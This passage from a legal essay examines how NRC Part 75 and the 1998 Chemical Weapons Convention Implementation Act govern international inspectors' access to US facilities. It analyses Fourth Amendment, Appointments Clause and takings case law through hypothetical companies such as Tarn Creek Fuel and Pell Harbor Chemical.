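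The company can also apply for an exemption under section 75.3. The NRC may grant one if it is lawful, in the public interest, consistent with the safeguards agreements and no threat to the common defense and security. Because of the agreements, the NRC could not exempt Tarn Creek from inspections that the United States has promised to allow. An exemption is more useful for small burdens. In 1980, a commenter objected to giving advance notice of routine shipments such as uranium hexafluoride "heels", the residue left in emptied cylinders. The NRC replied that an exemption might provide relief.

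The US government may ask the IAEA to exempt some material from safeguards, such as gram quantities in instruments or material for non-nuclear uses. The IAEA may also end safeguards on material that is used up or too diluted for any relevant nuclear use. Inspectors then have no right to inspect the material, but Tarn Creek must not store exempted material with material still under safeguards.

Tarn Creek pays most of these costs itself. The NRC must tell the company which extraordinary expenses the IAEA has agreed to repay and how to document the requests that cause them. The company would be wise to check whether a large expense qualifies before incurring it. The NRC indicated in 1980 that it might use the agreement's dispute-settlement procedures if the IAEA were slow to pay.

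### What happens if the company refuses

If Tarn Creek's management refuses to let the inspectors in after the NRC has approved the inspection and confirmed them, the NRC can seek an injunction or a civil penalty, or even revoke the license. Civil penalties apply to breaches of the license and of many regulations, so Tarn Creek would also be liable to one if it admitted the inspectors but ignored the material balance areas it had opposed.

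Criminal penalties require a willful violation or a conspiracy to commit one, so an honest misunderstanding about credentials should not lead to prosecution. Section 75.53 exempts some sections of Part 75 from these penalties, including sections 75.7 (notices), 75.13 (sensitive information) and 75.15 (facility attachments). It does not exempt section 75.8 or the sections on design information, accounting records and inventory reports. Managers who deliberately block an approved routine inspection, or who falsify the reports inspectors come to check, could therefore face prosecution.

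### Changes in 2026

Most of Part 75 has stayed the same during a broad rewriting of American nuclear regulation. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules. Congress had already told the Commission to create a new framework for advanced reactors. The Commission established that framework, Part 53, in a final rule on March 30, 2026, according to its later proposal on security (NRC, 2026).

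On the same day, the NRC amended the definitions in Part 75 to include the new licenses. A "facility" now includes any plant or location with a Part 53 license to possess more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. An effective kilogram is a safeguards unit that varies with the type of material, and for natural uranium it equals 10,000 ordinary kilograms. Section 75.2 already applied to everyone with an NRC license, so the amendment may have done little more than prevent a company that builds a novel reactor under Part 53 from claiming that its plant falls outside the definition because the license is new.

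The next change will probably concern microreactors, very small nuclear reactors. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* describes a faster licensing system in which one application could cover many sites and operators could run reactors remotely. The heading of a correction to NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) lists Part 75 among the regulations that the proposal would amend. The September edition of Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final rule as due on January 26, 2027. If companies install many reactors with few staff on site, the NRC and the IAEA will have more places to visit, and there may be no one at the entrance to check inspectors' credentials.

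Other NRC rules and proposals from 2026 do not amend Part 75. The security proposal of June 26 deals with physical protection, drug testing and classified information in other parts of the regulations. A proposal on materials licensing matters more to Tarn Creek because it would revise Part 70, which covers enriched uranium. But according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*, Part 75 is not among the seven parts it would amend. In the fall, the NRC issued a final rule on reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already authorized, which amends only Parts 50 and 53.

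Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to collect information from the public, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. The NRC's *OMB 30 day FRN Package for renewal of 10 CFR Part 75* (2026), released in May, is the paperwork for renewing the approval that covers reports under Part 75. Under section 75.5, only written interpretations by the NRC's General Counsel bind the Commission, unless the Commission specifically authorizes others. That section will expire on January 8, 2027, unless the NRC extends it. If it expires, licensees will still have to admit inspectors.

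## The constitutional dispute over international inspectors, from 1978 to today

If the NRC took Tarn Creek Fuel to court for turning inspectors away, the company could argue that Part 75 violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause. IAEA inspectors come without a warrant, and the company must admit them even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

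The government could not defeat this argument by pointing to its agreement with the IAEA, because a treaty cannot authorize what the Constitution forbids. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and the military claimed that an agreement with Britain allowed it to try her without a jury. The Supreme Court ruled that it could not. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the President from the Constitution's limits. Only three justices joined his opinion, but none of the others disagreed with that statement, as the law professor Ronald Rotunda pointed out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998).

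Congress therefore cannot send a foreign inspector into a building that a federal inspector could not lawfully enter. Most of the dispute is about what the Fourth Amendment allows federal inspectors to do.

### From housing inspections to motel registers

The modern law begins with two cases from 1967. Roland Camara lived behind the shop he leased in a San Francisco apartment building. He refused three times to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, the Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but it created a kind that was easy to get, the administrative warrant. The city only had to show that it chose buildings by reasonable standards, such as the time since the last inspection or the condition of the area, and needed no evidence about Camara's rooms in particular. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same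 day, the Court extended the rule to business premises in the case of Norman See, who had refused to open his locked warehouse to a fire inspector.

The Court soon made an exception for businesses with a long history of close supervision. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents had broken the lock on a New York caterer's liquor storeroom after its president refused to open it. The Court said that Congress could allow warrantless inspections of liquor dealers. The caterer still won, because Congress had made refusal punishable by a fine and had not authorized forced entry.

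*United States v. Biswell* (1972) is closer to the nuclear case because it involved a federal license. A New Mexico pawnshop operator was licensed to deal in sporting weapons. After a Treasury agent showed him the law that permitted inspections, he unlocked his storeroom, where the agent found two sawed-off rifles. The Court upheld the search. It reasoned that a dealer who chooses such a business and accepts a federal license knows that inspections come with it, and that inspections must be frequent and unannounced to work.

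In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down the power of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to inspect businesses without a warrant. An OSHA inspector had come to an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho only because it had turned up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and sent him away. The government argued that businesses in interstate commerce had in effect accepted such regulation, but the Court called this consent a fiction. It treated closely regulated industries as an exception and expected most other businesses to let inspectors in voluntarily.

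In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court extended the exception to mines. The president of a Wisconsin quarry company had stopped a federal inspection because the inspector had no warrant. The Court thought a warrant would have added little protection. Rotunda identifies three reasons: the law required inspections of all mines at set intervals, published standards told operators what inspectors would check, and an operator who refused entry got a court hearing before any inspector could enter. The Court also rejected the argument that only old industries can be closely regulated. The justices said this rule would exempt a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power from even a carefully designed inspection program.

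The test that courts now use comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law on vehicle dismantlers. Burger had neither the license nor the record book that the law required, and the officers found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court decided that junkyards were closely regulated. The rules for dismantlers were fairly new, but the U.S. Supreme Court saw the business as a branch of the much older trade in junk and secondhand goods. Inspections of such an industry without a warrant are reasonable if they meet three conditions:

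1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further the scheme.
3. The scheme is certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections are lawful and what they cover, and it must limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

(New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's own constitution in 1992, but that ruling does not bind federal inspectors.)

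*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the category of closely regulated industries. Los Angeles required motels to keep guest records and let the police inspect them at any time without a warrant. Motel owners Naranjibhai and Ramilaben Patel sued. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) noted that it had recognized only four such industries, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists as selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running an automobile junkyard. The Court held that hotels did not belong with them because nothing about running a hotel posed a comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Most of the rules for hotels also apply to many other businesses, so an exception broad enough to include hotels would have displaced the general rule.

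Outside the category, a business must have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing. The vote was five to four. Rory Little thought, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, that the Court had restricted its earlier doctrine. Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent noted that lower courts had already put pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers in the category.

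Lower courts have still had to decide case by case which industries are closely regulated. In *Liberty Coins v. Goodman* (2018), a federal appeals court held that precious metals dealers in Ohio were, but in *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), another held that the medical profession as a whole was not. A government that wants to inspect a new industry, such as AI, cannot assume that the exception will cover it.

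### Part 75 under the Burger test

Commercial nuclear power is not one of the four industries in *Patel*, but it fits the Court's reasons much better than hotels do. An accident or theft at a nuclear plant could endanger many people. The main rules are specific to the industry, and nobody may enter it without a license. The remark about nuclear power in *Dewey* suggests the justices saw the industry as a natural candidate, though the remark was not necessary to the decision. A court would probably treat Tarn Creek as closely regulated.

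The government's interest in keeping Johnson's promise also seems substantial, and courts tend to defer to it on foreign policy. Tarn Creek could object that inspections in a nuclear-weapon state are largely symbolic. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test, partly because the test was easy to evade and served a mainly symbolic purpose. But IAEA inspections in the United States also have practical purposes.

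Necessity is the weakest point in the government's case, though the government would probably win on it with some difficulty. In *Biswell*, a warrant requirement could have given a gun dealer time to hide weapons. The IAEA gives the government notice, so in most cases there would be time to get a warrant. Tarn Creek could add that Congress chose warrants for chemical inspections in 1998, apparently because it didn't think they would defeat the treaty. The government would answer that nuclear inspections are part of a continuous accounting system, in which a delay can make missing material harder to trace. It could also say that other countries might copy any delay that American law allowed.

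Part 75 does better as a substitute for a warrant, because the written notice, the list of permitted activities and the NRC's control over entry limit the inspectors' discretion. Unlike the mining law, it does not set how often inspectors come, but neither did the law in *Burger*, which the Court accepted because other limits on the officers were adequate.

The protection is weaker for ad hoc inspections, which are not confined to strategic points, and weaker still for special inspections. A company would have its strongest case against Part 75 if it faced a special inspection of a building that holds no uranium.

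If a court decided instead that nuclear companies were not closely regulated, Part 75 would be vulnerable to challenge under *Patel*, because licensees must admit inspectors without first getting a hearing.

No court seems to have ruled on an IAEA inspection of an American licensee, and none of the writers in this debate cites such a ruling. Any view of how Part 75 would fare in court is therefore a prediction based on cases about inspections of gun dealers, quarries and junkyards.

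### Whether accepting a license counts as consent

A search needs no warrant if the owner consents, and the government could also argue that Tarn Creek consented by applying for its license knowing that the NRC's regulations came with it. But the company had no other lawful way to make fuel, so this is not consent in the ordinary sense. Such bargains fall under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one the government could have withheld altogether.

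*Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (1992), a study by Jerry Stockton, Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman for the Defense Nuclear Agency, is the fullest treatment of the issue for arms control. They start with *Zap v. United States* (1946), in which the Supreme Court held that a government contractor who had agreed to let officials inspect his accounts had given up his claim to privacy in the records of his government contracts. In *United States v. Geophysical Corp. of Alaska*, a federal appeals court upheld a rule that companies exploring for offshore oil and gas must give the government their data. The court found the condition rationally related to the permit because the government needed the data to manage the resource.

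The court in *Parks v. Watson* reached the opposite result. A city had agreed to sell land to a developer only if he gave it his geothermal wells for nothing. The court held the condition invalid because the wells had no rational connection with the city's purposes in selling the land. Stockton and his co-authors concluded that the government can probably require licensees to accept inspections rationally related to its interest, but they did not conclude that it can make every licensee waive every objection. They found no decision on a federal licensing scheme designed to obtain such waivers from a broad class of businesses.

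Rotunda rejects the whole approach. He argues that a waiver is a voluntary surrender of a known right, and that people who must sign one to get a benefit are not acting voluntarily. If the government could demand a waiver from its contractors, he reasons, it could demand one from public housing tenants, or make people give up free speech or the protection against cruel and unusual punishment. The comparison with punishment is weak, since people can validly consent to a search but not to torture. The tenant example is better because it shows why the condition has to be connected to the license, and why a vague appeal to the license holder's choice is not enough.

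Part 75 has that connection, because Tarn Creek's license lets it hold uranium and the inspectors check what it does with the uranium. A condition that opened its managers' homes to inspection would be much harder to defend.

The most important recent support for license conditions comes from *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a case about access to farms. California had given union organizers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Supreme Court held that this took the growers' property without compensation. The Court explained that its ruling did not threaten most government inspections, because the government may require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, license or registration. One of its examples was inspection of nuclear material under section 161o of the Atomic Energy Act, which the NRC cited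 as authority for Part 75.

*Cedar Point* was about property rights, not the Fourth Amendment, and the Court did not mention the IAEA. International safeguards inspections also differ somewhat from health and safety inspections. Even so, the passage makes it harder to argue that requiring a nuclear licensee to admit inspectors is an improper condition of the license.

### The fight over chemical inspections

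Arms control lawyers took up these questions in earnest after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles, under a treaty with more intrusive inspections than any earlier one between them. David Koplow (1988), in *Arms Control Inspection*, argued that the United States could carry out many of the procedures under discussion, but that some would require a warrant and others could not be carried out even with one. He wanted negotiators to consider the Fourth Amendment before they made commitments. He saw no such problem with inspections of the government's own sites, because the government has no constitutional rights against itself.

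A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can fail to qualify for either kind of warrant. If a foreign government singles out a private site on a weak suspicion, the choice is neither neutral nor backed by strong evidence.

Burrus Carnahan argued in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991) that the Fourth Amendment does not cover inspections by an international organization, just as it does not cover searches by private individuals. Stockton and his co-authors disagreed. They regarded the inspections as action by the United States, because Congress would have to authorize them, federal officials would take part from the first visa to the last report, and the government would have to compel anyone who refused. Their answer seems right, because the government would be forcing the owner to admit the inspectors, whoever employed them.

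They thought Congress could make most of the draft convention constitutional. It could bring routine inspections within the closely regulated exception by creating a detailed regulatory scheme for plants with the most dangerous chemicals. The negotiators would also have to define how often inspectors could come and what they could search. Challenge inspections were "especially troublesome" because they rest on suspicion, and the Fourth Amendment protects people most when they are under suspicion. The study proposed extending the regulatory scheme to challenge inspections of declared plants and using administrative warrants for undeclared sites. It also proposed barring courts from stopping inspections and letting the owners sue for damages instead.

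On September 10, 1996, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the Convention's constitutionality. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) set out a more cautious plan. The government would first ask for consent, which it expected to get in most cases because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If the owner refused, it would seek an administrative warrant for a declared plant, even in a challenge inspection, and might need a criminal search warrant for an undeclared site. The department thought that if the government lacked the evidence for a criminal warrant, the United States would still be in compliance, because the Convention made allowance for constitutional obligations. When an owner refused consent, the plan allowed a search without a warrant only in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies.

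Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the senators that this meant the government could not give inspectors the access the treaty needed without violating Americans' constitutional rights. He also attacked the closely regulated exception as "pernicious to the core". He argued that the Fourth Amendment requires particular facts to justify a search, and that regularity and notice cannot replace them. Tanzman himself had called it ironic that intrusive and specific inspection rules could legally substitute for the protection of a warrant.

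Pilon's criticism of the exception is serious and applies to Part 75 as much as to chemical plants. But it is an argument for changing the law, because the Supreme Court has accepted the exception since the 1970s. His dilemma is real for challenge inspections of undeclared private sites but has much less force for routine inspections, because selecting sites neutrally is enough for an administrative warrant.

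Rotunda relied heavily on *Barlow's*. If OSHA could not inspect workplaces without a warrant, he argued, international inspectors could hardly search them more thoroughly without one. He added that soap makers and private garages fall outside the exception for closely regulated businesses, and he read *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) as putting the chemical industry outside it too. The Court in *Dow* did not go quite that far. It allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from the air but recognized that the company could expect privacy inside its buildings.

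The obvious reply is to get a warrant, which was the only thing missing in *Barlow's*. The Justice Department described chemical manufacturing as pervasively regulated, mainly because of four environmental laws, but it did so to justify administrative warrants, not to avoid them. *Patel* has since weakened that description, because environmental laws apply to many kinds of business. Under *Camara*, however, even an ordinary business can be subject to an administrative warrant.

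Rotunda also used *Chandler* to argue that the Convention's loopholes made its searches unreasonable. Inspectors could examine vehicles leaving a challenged site, but not personal passenger cars, so a violator could carry chemicals out in the trunk of one. Stockton's study had recommended this exemption to protect privacy. Hardly any inspection system could pass if broad searches were unconstitutional because they intrude too much and narrow ones because they miss too much, and *Chandler* probably does not require that result.

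The proposal to stop courts from blocking inspections was harder to defend. Its supporters feared that a single injunction could put the United States in breach. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that such a ban in a bill of April 1997 was unconstitutional. They also doubted that the government could get warrants for most challenge inspections, which would leave an injunction as the owner's only effective protection. Rotunda and Pilon argued similarly that damages can make up for lost property, but that Congress cannot buy the right to conduct unlawful searches, any more than it can silence people and pay them for it.

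Congress answered many of these objections with the consent-and-warrant procedure in the 1998 act. But the Cato Institute's *Constitutional Problems Enforcing Biological Weapons Convention* raised them again when the Clinton administration supported inspections for biological weapons.

### Foreign inspectors and federal power

In *The new sovereignty and the old constitution* (1998), John Yoo raised an objection based on the Appointments Clause, which a warrant does not fully answer. The clause sets out how the President, the courts and the heads of departments appoint federal officers, with the Senate's consent for the most senior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be appointed in this way. This lets voters hold elected politicians responsible for what officers do.

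Yoo argued that the OPCW's inspectors would have such authority. They would choose sites, enter private property, question staff and test samples, and federal law would punish people who interfered. No American official appoints them and the President cannot dismiss them, so voters would have nobody to remove if the inspectors abused their powers. Pilon agreed, and added that the people had never given Congress a power to pass on to foreign officials.

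The Justice Department replied that the Appointments Clause covers only people who already hold a position in the federal government, whereas OPCW inspectors work for an international organization. Yoo thought this reading made the clause too easy to avoid. In *Buckley*, Congress had given itself a role in appointing the Federal Election Commission. Under the department's reading, he wrote, Congress could have avoided the problem by giving the commission's powers to private citizens.

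Later cases partly support each side. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court said that an officer must hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority, which favors the department. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy program because the agency kept control of the decisions. That suggests a compromise in which outsiders may do much of the work if an American official has the final say.

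Yoo had proposed something similar. According to the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional*, he told a Senate hearing that American officials must review inspection requests against Fourth Amendment standards. In his article he also suggested relying on the owner's consent, or barring prosecutors from using what inspectors found. He preferred a voluntary agreement between the inspectors' organization and each plant, although he recognized that this would not work for challenge inspections of unwilling owners.

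Part 75 is easier to defend on this point than the system Yoo criticized, because the NRC makes the final decision on each inspection. The inspectors use some judgment on site, for instance when they ask for an extra sample, but they follow an approach the government has approved.

### Trade secrets as private property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Carnahan cites a chemical industry warning that losing a trade secret could cripple a giant company and put a small one out of business.

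Rotunda argued that the government would owe compensation if an inspector it had let in stole a secret. The Convention protects confidential information "not related to this Convention", but he pointed out that most secrets at a chemical plant concern chemicals and so could count as related. He also argued that the inspectors' right of entry was itself a taking, however brief their visits. He relied on *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), which held that a landlord was owed compensation for a small cable television installation on her building.

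After *Cedar Point*, the argument about entry largely fails where access is a reasonable condition of a license, but the argument about secrets is harder to dismiss. In *Monsanto*, the company had given the government data on its pesticides to register them. It had no claim for data it submitted knowing the law allowed their disclosure, but it could have one where the law had promised confidentiality. Tarn Creek knows that its design information will go to the IAEA, so it could hardly demand payment for that alone. But it has not agreed to let an inspector pass the design of its pellet line to a competitor, and the IAEA has a duty to protect such secrets.

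Even a valid claim might be difficult to prove. Inspectors generally have immunity for their official acts, and an American court may be unable to make a foreign inspector testify. Carnahan wanted the OPCW to adopt a policy of waiving immunity when a government had credible evidence of industrial espionage, although he worried that false accusations could make inspectors timid. Rotunda wanted the US government to bear the cost if an inspector ignored a subpoena, since it had let the inspector in. Stockton and his co-authors proposed creating an administrative procedure for paying claims and adding a warning to the existing regulations that secrets might reach the international organization. The warning would help the government more than the companies, because under *Monsanto* a company that submits data despite knowing it might be disclosed has a weaker claim.

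## 1998: consent first, then a warrant, for chemical plants

Congress could not copy the nuclear rule because most chemical plants had no federal operating license that could require them to admit inspectors. A company that made solvents or plastics might hold environmental permits and sell to the government, but it did not need a federal agency's approval to be in the chemical business.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) requires U.S. companies that handle chemicals covered by the Convention to keep records and send reports to the government, which passes on what the OPCW needs. Officials therefore know where the plants are and what they make, but they have no license to revoke. Congress could have created a license similar to Australia's permits. Australian legislation makes it an offense to produce scheduled chemicals except as a permit allows, or to breach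 a permit's conditions.

By the time Congress passed the act, the Senate had also settled the question of warrants.

### What the Senate demanded in 1997

The Convention needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In the previous Congress, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had recommended it with seven conditions and 11 declarations (*Senate Executive Report 104-33*). According to a speech in the Congressional Record, the list had grown to 33 conditions by April 1997, and the negotiators agreed on 28 of them. On April 24 the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Convention with 28 conditions, all binding on the President. The vote was 74 to 26, so the Convention would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no.

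Four of the conditions matter most to private plants:

- Condition 12: nothing in the Convention requires or authorizes legislation that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States".
- Condition 16: if an OPCW employee willfully leaks an American company's secrets and the company loses money, the organization must waive the employee's immunity. Otherwise the United States withholds half its annual contribution until the OPCW does so or the company is satisfied.
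- Condition 18: no sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.
- Condition 28: if an owner withholds consent, the government must first obtain an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection.

President Clinton had to certify the last two before he could ratify the treaty. He certified them the next day, in the White House's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1997). When Congress wrote the inspection rules, it worked from the promise the President had made.

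### Section 6712

Section 6712 of title 22 of the U.S. Code is a single sentence that bars the government from requiring anyone to waive "any right under the Constitution" as a condition for getting a federal contract or "any benefit from the United States". The ban covers waivers "for any purpose related to this chapter or the Convention".

For chemical inspections, section 6712 forbids the government to require a waiver of constitutional rights as a condition of a federal benefit. The chapter does not define "benefit", but a federal permit would probably count. A chemical company could then rely on the section to refuse a permit condition that required it to give up its right to demand a warrant.

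Section 6712 does not ban all license conditions. Courts allow some inspections of closely regulated industries without a warrant, so a license condition that requires a company in such an industry to admit inspectors might not waive any constitutional right. The section applies only to the Convention and the 1998 act, so it does not affect Part 75. A later Congress could also repeal it or make an exception. These limits matter little for chemical plants, because a separate section requires consent or a warrant.

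The idea had appeared by 1997, when a Senate bill printed in the Congressional Record included a section headed "No abridgement of constitutional rights".

Congress also closed two other routes around the owner's right to refuse. The U.S. Code's *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors* (2011) repeats the ban for federal contractors but lets agencies reserve the right to check the contractor's work in their contracts. The Pentagon can thus send its own staff to check whether a company is making the gas masks it ordered, but cannot use the contract to make the company give up its right to refuse OPCW inspectors.

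The other provision covers facility agreements, in which the United States and the OPCW settle how a particular site will be inspected. Under section 6722 of the U.S. Code, these agreements may not limit the owner's right to withhold consent. A nuclear facility attachment, by contrast, becomes part of the plant's license.

### A phosgene plant refuses entry

The act made the State Department the National Authority, which deals with the OPCW and must authorize every inspection. In June 1999, Clinton's Executive Order 13128 gave the Commerce Department power to obtain and execute warrants. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued interim rules on December 30, 1999, more than two and a half years after the Convention took effect. The bureau revised them in a final rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

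Pell Harbor Chemical, an invented company, makes 5,000 metric tons of phosgene a year. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and industry now uses it to make plastics. The Convention lists it in Schedule 3. Plants that make more than 200 metric tons of a Schedule 3 chemical a year are subject to inspection, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

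The OPCW's Technical Secretariat must give the State Department at least 120 hours' notice before a team reaches a Schedule 3 plant, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. The State Department should then send the company written notice within six hours, giving the type of inspection, the basis for choosing the plant, the dates and the inspectors' names. The Commerce Department separately faxes the company to ask whether it consents and whether it would like free help from an advance team.

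Suppose both notices arrive at 3 p.m. The plant manager has four hours to answer. She must have authority to decide for the company, but she needs no reason to refuse. She refuses, and at 7 p.m. Commerce starts to seek an administrative warrant. The inspectors are due in 110 hours, and only Thursday and Friday are ordinary court days.

Commerce prepares an affidavit, a sworn written statement, for a federal judge. Pell Harbor will not be there when the judge considers it. For a Schedule 3 plant, the U.S. Code requires the affidavit to establish these points:

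- The Convention is in force for the United States.
- The plant has to report data and is subject to routine inspection.
- The purpose is to verify that the plant's activities match its declaration.
- The inspectors want to search or seize particular items, documents and areas, which the affidavit identifies.
- The plant has had no more than one routine inspection that calendar year, and this one will not take the number in the United States above 20.
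- The Secretariat selected the plant at random, by the Convention's procedures.
- The inspection will start and finish between stated times.
- It will not exceed the Convention's time limit, which is 24 hours for this kind of plant, unless the company agrees.

Commerce can support most of this from its own files, because it receives the declarations and hosts the inspections. The random selection is harder to check because it took place in The Hague. The government must give the judge the information the Secretariat supplied about the selection, but the judge will probably have to trust that the software worked as intended.

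For more dangerous chemicals, inspections depend on risk rather than random selection. For a Schedule 2 plant, the affidavit must show that the Secretariat considered the risk from the chemical, the nature of the site and the results of earlier inspections. For a private Schedule 1 facility, the timing and intensity of the inspection must reflect the risk. These criteria limit the Secretariat's discretion, but less than random selection does.

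The cap of 20 is slightly ambiguous. Commerce applies it to the combined inspections of Schedule 3 plants and plants that make large amounts of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (most carbon compounds outside the schedules). The act refers more broadly to "the number of routine inspections in the United States". Late in a busy year, Pell Harbor could argue that inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites also counted toward the 20. Commerce would answer that its reading follows the Convention, and Pell Harbor would not be present to respond.

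Suppose the judge signs the warrant on Friday. When the inspectors arrive on Monday with their Commerce escorts, the company has to admit them. Its refusal has cost the government some work and the inspectors no time. It may even have given Pell Harbor a more tightly defined inspection. A company that consents agrees to open any area and produce any record that the inspectors need for their purpose, and the leader of Commerce's team decides whether a request is reasonable. Under a warrant, the company can hold the inspectors to the areas and documents listed. (It could also have asked for a facility agreement, which must list what inspectors may and may not examine.)

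If the judge took until Tuesday, the inspectors would have to wait, because nothing in the act lets them in without consent or a warrant. The government has less time for more dangerous chemicals, as Commerce's rules show:

| Type of site | Annual amount that makes it subject to inspection | Minimum notice of a routine inspection | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Over 100 grams | 24 hours before the team reaches the United States | Set by facility agreement |
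| Schedule 2 | Over 10 kilograms, 1 metric ton or 10 metric tons, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before it reaches the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Over 200 metric tons | 120 hours before it reaches the plant | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | Over 200 metric tons | 120 hours before it reaches the plant | 24 hours |

If the State Department uses its full six hours and the company its full four, Commerce has 38 hours to get a warrant for a Schedule 2 plant. For a Schedule 1 facility, it has 14 hours before the inspectors land, plus their travel time to the site. That may be enough, since the affidavit follows a fixed pattern and the judge has little discretion, but it leaves almost no time to correct a mistake in the paperwork.

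The act's detailed rules on administrative warrants cover only routine inspections, and its definition of those excludes an initial inspection, the OPCW's first visit to certain sites. Commerce nevertheless promises in its regulations to seek administrative warrants for both. For a first visit, the government would presumably rely on a more general sentence in the act that lets it apply for a search warrant after notifying the owner.

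### When a refusal becomes an offense

Section 6726 makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry or inspection, or to disrupt or delay an inspection "authorized by this chapter". That seems to conflict with the manager's right to say no.

Whether a refusal is an offense depends on when the chapter authorizes an inspection. The State Department sends its authorization with the written notice, before the company has answered. If that were enough, Pell Harbor's manager would have broken the law by using a right that section 6725 gave her. Courts try not to read one part of a statute so that it cancels another, so the better reading is that the chapter authorizes entry only when the owner has consented or a judge has issued a warrant, in addition to the State Department's approval. The manager could therefore lawfully refuse on Wednesday, but refusing on Monday, after the warrant, would be an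 offense.

The act has no rule on withdrawing consent, so a company that consents and then changes its mind is in a less certain position. People can usually withdraw their consent to an ordinary search, but a company that did so halfway through a visit would also be disrupting an inspection that was lawful when it began. A cautious company would withdraw its consent before the inspectors arrive and say clearly that it wants a warrant.

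The U.S. Congress set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation of section 6726 and made each day of refusal a separate violation. A knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison, and a federal court can order the company to comply. A large chemical company could easily afford the fines. Commerce can suspend or revoke a company's export privileges only for offenses involving chemical weapons themselves, so it has no equivalent of the NRC's threat to close a plant. Enforcement depends mainly on the warrant, which Commerce can execute whether or not the company cooperates.

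A company's right to refuse an inspection does not extend to record-keeping and reporting. A company breaks the law if it willfully fails to keep the required records or submit its declaration, and the government can penalize it without first getting a warrant.

### Why a challenge inspection is harder

Suppose another member state suspects Pell Harbor of making nerve agent in a rented warehouse and requests a challenge inspection. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, any private site can be subject to a challenge, even one like this warehouse that has never appeared in a declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the inspectors to come from a special list.

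The OPCW may give only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The United States then has 108 hours to provide access, for a total of 120 hours, the same as for the phosgene plant. The company has four hours to answer Commerce's request for consent. If the government notifies the company immediately, up to 116 hours remain to get the warrant.

The evidence is a bigger problem than the deadline. If Pell Harbor refuses, Commerce helps the Justice Department apply for a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. Secret production of nerve agent would clearly violate the act, which also made producing chemical weapons a federal crime, but the government has to connect the crime to this warehouse.

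Suppose the requesting state offers a satellite photograph of new ventilation equipment on the roof and a tip from a source it will not identify. On that evidence alone, an American judge should refuse the warrant, because many businesses install ventilation and the judge would have little basis for trusting a foreign intelligence service's anonymous source. The application would be much stronger if the source had accurately described the equipment inside and the FBI had found purchases of the necessary chemicals. The instruction to issue a warrant "promptly" applies to routine inspections and has no counterpart here.

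The result would be the same if the suspicion concerned the phosgene plant. The Senate's Condition 28 ruled out the Justice Department's 1996 plan to use administrative warrants for challenge inspections at declared plants, and the act did the same. The government could get an administrative warrant to check Pell Harbor's phosgene records after a random selection, but if it wanted to enter the same buildings because another country suspected a weapons program there, it would need probable cause.

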